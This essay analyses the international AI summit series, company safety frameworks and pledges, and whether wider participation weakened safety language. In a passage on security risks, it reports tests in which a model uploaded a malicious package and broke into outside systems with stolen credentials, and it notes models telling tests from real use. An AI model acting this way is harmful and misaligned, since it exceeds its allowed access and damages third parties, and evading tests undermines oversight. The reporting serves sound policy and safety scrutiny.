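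The table below sets METR's findings for seven of the original signatories beside the reviewers' grades for their safety frameworks.

| Company | Capability thresholds, December 2025 | Conditions for halting development, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
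| xAI | Yes | No | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No policy listed | No policy listed | D- |
| Mistral | No policy listed | No policy listed | F |

The grades are partly a matter of opinion. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral replied that the grading penalised open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls. But the Seoul commitments, which Mistral had accepted, made no exception for open models.

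Companies have a mixed record on other voluntary pledges too. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies' public behaviour against eight promises from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%.

Voluntary texts can achieve something. Companies wrote policies they might not otherwise have written, and some governments have since made similar demands. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. It is hard to prove that Seoul caused either, though the California law is close to the enforced transparency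 that Amodei wanted. The promise to stop is the most expensive one for companies to keep, and the voluntary system has so far protected it poorly.

### Work that continued elsewhere

In April 2025 the government of Singapore held a smaller conference on AI safety. Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives, and that 11 governments took part, including those of the United States and China. The result was the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas:

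1. Assessing AI systems, which includes developing risk thresholds and testing for dangerous behaviour.
2. Building trustworthy systems, with clear limits on acceptable behaviour and checks that a finished system respects them.
3. Controlling systems after release, through monitoring, kill switches and human oversight.

Tegmark said Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The Singapore meeting partly supports him, since rival companies and governments were able to agree there on what researchers should study. Tegmark noted that companies could do this without revealing their trade secrets. But it was a much easier agreement to reach than one on when to stop building a model.

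Bengio's scientific review also continued. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a UN scientific panel was to cover broader concerns. The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations that nominated advisers.

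The experts found that safety testing had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. India's technology minister wrote one of the forewords, and the British minister wrote in another that the Indian summit would showcase the report. The Paris organisers had done less for the first edition.

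### Amodei's forecast in late 2026

Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 only as a possibility, so it is too early to say he was wrong. One reasonable reading of "a country of geniuses" is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. As of December 2026, AI does not yet do that, but some forecasters think it soon could.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, supports a pause in frontier development. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they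 calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

There are reasons for caution. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November, so their methods had just failed badly, though by underestimating the speed-up. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler extrapolations mostly put the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, well before 2030, the date by which Amodei was almost certain.

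The security risks have also become more concrete. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, Smith reported. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

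In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested whether this explained its behavior by restarting the model at different points and editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

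The researchers attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. They found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, so it was far from a permanent loss of human control. But it resembles what Amodei warned about, models pursuing goals in unintended ways, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe.

These developments make the critics' urgency look justified, but they don't show that a stronger Paris Statement would have helped. The four incidents happened at the company with the best grade for its safety framework, and began with a configuration error that a paragraph on loss of control would hardly have prevented. Companies had already accepted much stronger wording in Seoul, and four of the leading ones later weakened their pledges. A public session on those pledges might have been more useful than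 better wording. Mistral would have had to explain why it had no framework, and companies expecting the same questions every year might have found it harder to weaken their commitments. But they were under competitive pressure to do so, and embarrassment might not have stopped them.

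## Did wider participation push safety aside?

Between Bletchley and Paris the summits grew much larger, and severe risks lost their central place. The newcomers may have brought their own concerns and crowded safety out. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a large and varied group can dilute a summit's focus and make agreement harder. If this explanation is right for Paris, the newcomers wanted less on safety than the earlier participants did, and the agenda changed because of them.

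### What the newcomers wanted

The organisers had consulted the public through an online consultation that the civic platform Make.org ran with Sciences Po, The Future Society and other partners from 16 September to 4 November 2024. According to the report on the results, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, about ten per person.

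Participants could vote for a proposal, against it or neutral. The analysts accepted 502 proposals as valid and sorted them like this:

1. They set aside any proposal with more than 60% of votes against it or more than 40% neutral.
2. A proposal with more than 60% in favour went into a "consensus zone". One with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a "controversy zone".
3. To remove borderline cases, they then kept only consensus proposals with over 63% in favour, and only controversial ones with under 55% in favour and over 20% against.
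4. They grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

Among the popular ideas, monitoring the expansion of AI and defining its role in society had the most proposals, with 34. This included keeping AI under human control to prevent abuses and "potential loss of control". Agreement with the idea was 86% in the online results of *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* Ten popular proposals were about AI's environmental impact, and eight were about protecting jobs.

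These counts depend a good deal on how the analysts grouped the proposals. Some of the 34 proposals were about preserving human contact in schools and social life, which has little to do with frontier AI. The largest group, with 56 proposals, was about using AI to simplify paperwork, and it was controversial. The voters were also self-selected. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes, although they make up 42% of the French population aged 16 and over. One proposal to stop using AI altogether got 49% in favour and 39% against, so worried people may have been more likely to take part. The participants were not asking for less caution, but the consultation can't show what the French public wanted, let alone the public worldwide.

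The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. They were more specific, supporting "clear thresholds for oversight" and a report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments. They also wanted a task force on labour-market disruption and a leaderboard comparing the energy efficiency of AI models.

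The summit produced something close to the last two of these four requests, which required little of companies. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) credited it with the job-market observatories and an AI Energy Score Leaderboard. Governments announced no thresholds and no report card, either of which could have embarrassed companies.

Jeanmaire and her co-authors, from The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique, then asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten measures. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on, and each measure's score was its average. Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems came first, with 7.25. Independent audits, with penalties for companies that broke their safety commitments, came second, with 6.52. Protections for labour, equity and sustainability came ninth,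 with 3.57.

The wording of the options makes it unclear how strongly this result supports safety. The red lines were for systems "incompatible with human rights obligations", so a group could rank them first out of concern about either police surveillance or loss of control. The respondents were civil society organisations, think tanks and academic institutions, so unions may have been missing, and they would probably have moved labour up the list. The survey is better evidence that these groups wanted binding rules than that they agreed on which risk was worst.

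Groups from the Global South have since made similar demands. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to agree on red lines for applications that threaten human rights, democracy or society. In July 2026 the alliance and four other coalitions set out a fuller list in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted bans or moratoriums on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Amodei shares their concern about such weapons, though they would disagree about much else. The coalitions also wanted governance to go "beyond technical safety" to include gender and social impacts.

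Governments are a different matter. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the AI strategy that the African Union adopted in July 2024, which groups the risks under four headings:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water;
- system-level risks, such as bias and failures of data protection;
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI;
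- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

None of these is about weapons or loss of control. A similar gap appeared in the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. "Safety" in those submissions probably covered much more than frontier AI. Still, if newcomers did weaken the Paris text, governments are more likely to have done it than the unions and rights groups, which had no visible role in the drafting.

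### Which causes came first

France had changed its priorities well before most of the newcomers could influence it. Pouget (2024) wrote that France had already "deprioritized" the risks that dominated Bletchley. The Carnegie Endowment published this commentary, *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, on 24 July 2024, nearly two months before the public consultation opened.

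| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| March 2024 | A French government commission on AI publishes its report |
| May 2024 | The Seoul summit drops "safety" from its title |
| Summer 2024 | The working groups for Paris begin; Pouget describes France's change of priorities |
| September to November 2024 | Public consultation |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election |
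| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the leaked draft of the Paris Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

Pouget traced the French position partly to the commission's report. The commission's members largely dismissed existential risk as hype, and suggested that such talk helped justify rules that would keep new companies out of a market led by American ones. They objected, for example, to a US order that made cloud providers report when foreigners trained powerful models. They saw the order as a way to slow foreign developers and reinforce American dominance. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later organised the summit.

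France also had a company to protect in Mistral, which was then valued at about $2 billion and relied heavily on open models. The French government had nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. Pouget warned that France would have to persuade other countries that it wasn't simply looking after its own would-be national champions.

The wider guest list fitted this strategy. Pouget noted that many countries worried most about missing out on AI, so openness would appeal to them more than a focus on future dangers. He suggested that France could win support by emphasising risks that mattered more to them. The commission had already named some of these, including job disruption, concentrated power and the loss of languages. On this reading, France's wish for an alternative to the Anglo-American approach explains both the broader participation and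 the weaker attention to severe risks, so neither need have caused the other.

The commission's complaints were about competition with American companies, and France would have had those complaints at a summit of any size. Wider participation may still have reinforced the French choice of agenda, because a host who hopes to attract 100 countries will choose subjects they care about.

The search for investment probably also helped push safety aside. A government advertising its electricity to data-centre builders has little reason to feature warnings about AI in the main hall. Deals on the scale of the €109 billion that Macron announced usually take months to arrange, so the French government was probably courting investors while it planned the programme. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and Britain had also wanted AI investment when it hosted a summit on catastrophic risk.

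DeepSeek's R1 model is a poor explanation for the agenda, because it came out three weeks before the summit, when the working groups had been meeting for months. R1 seemed to show that a company with far less money than the American leaders could nearly match them, which encouraged those who hoped Europe could catch up. It could have affected the speeches, and perhaps the final drafting, but not the choice of the five themes.

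The change of government in Washington also can't explain the themes, because France chose them while Joe Biden was still president. It could have affected the wording of the Statement, but it probably wasn't why the safety paragraph was short. After November the French knew that they would need Trump's officials to sign, and a short safety paragraph might have seemed less likely to annoy them. But if the drafters had cut safety for that reason, they would probably also have cut the passages on multilateralism, inclusion and the environment, which those officials reportedly disliked most. They kept those passages.

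### Whether more signatories mean a weaker text

According to the argument from consensus, wider participation can weaken language on safety even if no newcomer is hostile to it. If every government has to accept every sentence, the most reluctant one limits how strong each sentence can be, and a larger group is more likely to include a reluctant government. Suppose each government independently has a 98% chance of accepting a pointed sentence about loss of control. The chance that all of them accept it is about 57% with 28 governments, 31% with 58, and 18% with 86. Drafters who want every government to sign will therefore prefer sentences that nobody could object to.

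Governments don't decide independently of one another, and they can refuse to sign a non-binding statement. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, so its vague wording did not secure unanimity for the organisers.

The list of signatories also gives reason to doubt that wider participation pushed safety aside. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 22 had endorsed the much stronger warnings at Bletchley. Another 21 belonged to the EU, which had endorsed the Bletchley text as a bloc and passed an AI Act that, as Pouget noted, covers misuse and loss of control. France could probably have repeated the Bletchley warnings and still had the support of about 43 of the 58, unless many of them had changed their minds, as France had.

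There is no public record of governments weakening a draft that was stronger on safety. The leaked draft already had the safety paragraph that appeared in the final text, though earlier versions might have said more.

An agreement with many members can also be strong. Velasco and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and credit part of its success to a clearly defined scope. A few dozen countries signed it at first, and every UN member has since ratified it. The Paris organisers chose a scope that ran from copyright to nuclear power stations, and even 20 countries would have struggled to say anything specific about all of it.

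### New Delhi

The next summit supports the consensus argument better. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, and tens of thousands of people attended. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The total later reached 91, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. That figure includes organisations, although some reports describe all 91 signatories as countries. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China.

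Bhavsar (2026) reproduced the declaration's full text in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. Its wording is milder than that of the Paris Statement. The section called "Secure and Trusted AI" is two short paragraphs, in which the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. They do not mention thresholds or loss of control. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear anywhere in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times.

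Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that companies also made two voluntary commitments of their own, one of which was to publish anonymised information on how people use AI systems. That information could be useful to labour ministries, but the commitment is much weaker on safety than the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control.

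The New Delhi text had the most signatories and the weakest language on safety. But the number of countries, the host and the American position had all changed at once. The text also omits "inclusive" and "diversity", words that US officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. The influence of one powerful government that dislikes binding rules could explain much of this, even if the other 85 signatories played no part. Four summits are too few to separate the effects.

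The declaration also said little about the subjects that were supposed to have replaced safety. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), republished by the Global Network Initiative, criticised it for failing to address human rights or provide any way to track voluntary commitments. The article credited India with bringing civil society sessions into the official programme, but found that broader participation had done little to connect those discussions with decisions, and that organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke. Two of its four authors' organisations had ample opportunity to speak there, having co-hosted a side event for more than 400 people.

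This finding counts against the claim that civil society diluted the text, since people can't weaken a declaration they have no part in writing. CSIS had seen a similar separation in Paris, where investors pursued business while everyone else seemed to be at a different summit. Safety researchers and rights groups were shut out of much the same discussions.

### A smaller group inside a larger summit

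The UN Dialogue in Geneva was broader still. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Frontier AI is not among them. Most non-government groups had ranked safety first in their submissions, but the list is much closer to what governments had asked for.

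The same meeting heard from the UN's scientific panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. A universal forum can therefore hear a blunt account of the risks, but someone else still has to negotiate a response.

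Velasco and colleagues had proposed a way to do that in their 2025 memo. They would divide the summits into two tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of the most advanced AI | AI in the public interest and wider effects on society |
| Members | Countries chosen by criteria such as AI capability, expertise and regulation; leading companies, possibly as observers | A broader set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by the steering committee |
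| Agenda | Set by the member countries, over several years | Set by the host |

Political declarations would focus on Track 1. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises, and past, present and future hosts would plan together. This would address a problem that was obvious in Paris, where a new host could lose interest in what companies had promised the previous one. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues renewed the proposal in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, arguing that wider public engagement should not come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance".

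A smaller group would still have to include the countries that matter most. The memo's list of 16 possible members includes both the United States and China, so either could block a strong text as easily as at a large summit. The smaller group would have the advantage of time and expertise, since officials could spend two days on thresholds without also having to settle copyright and energy use.

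The plan would be harder to defend as fair. No African or Latin American country is on the list. Kenya signed at Bletchley and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but it would be left in Track 2. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, and they would choose the hosts. The companies might get observer seats. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, although according to the memo, authors did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

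Its executive summary offers civil society no comparable seat. Judging by the consultations, this is a mistake even from a safety advocate's point of view, because experts and civil society groups supported thresholds, audits and penalties more clearly than most governments did. Giving them a few seats in Track 1 would add people who want to know whether companies have kept their promises.
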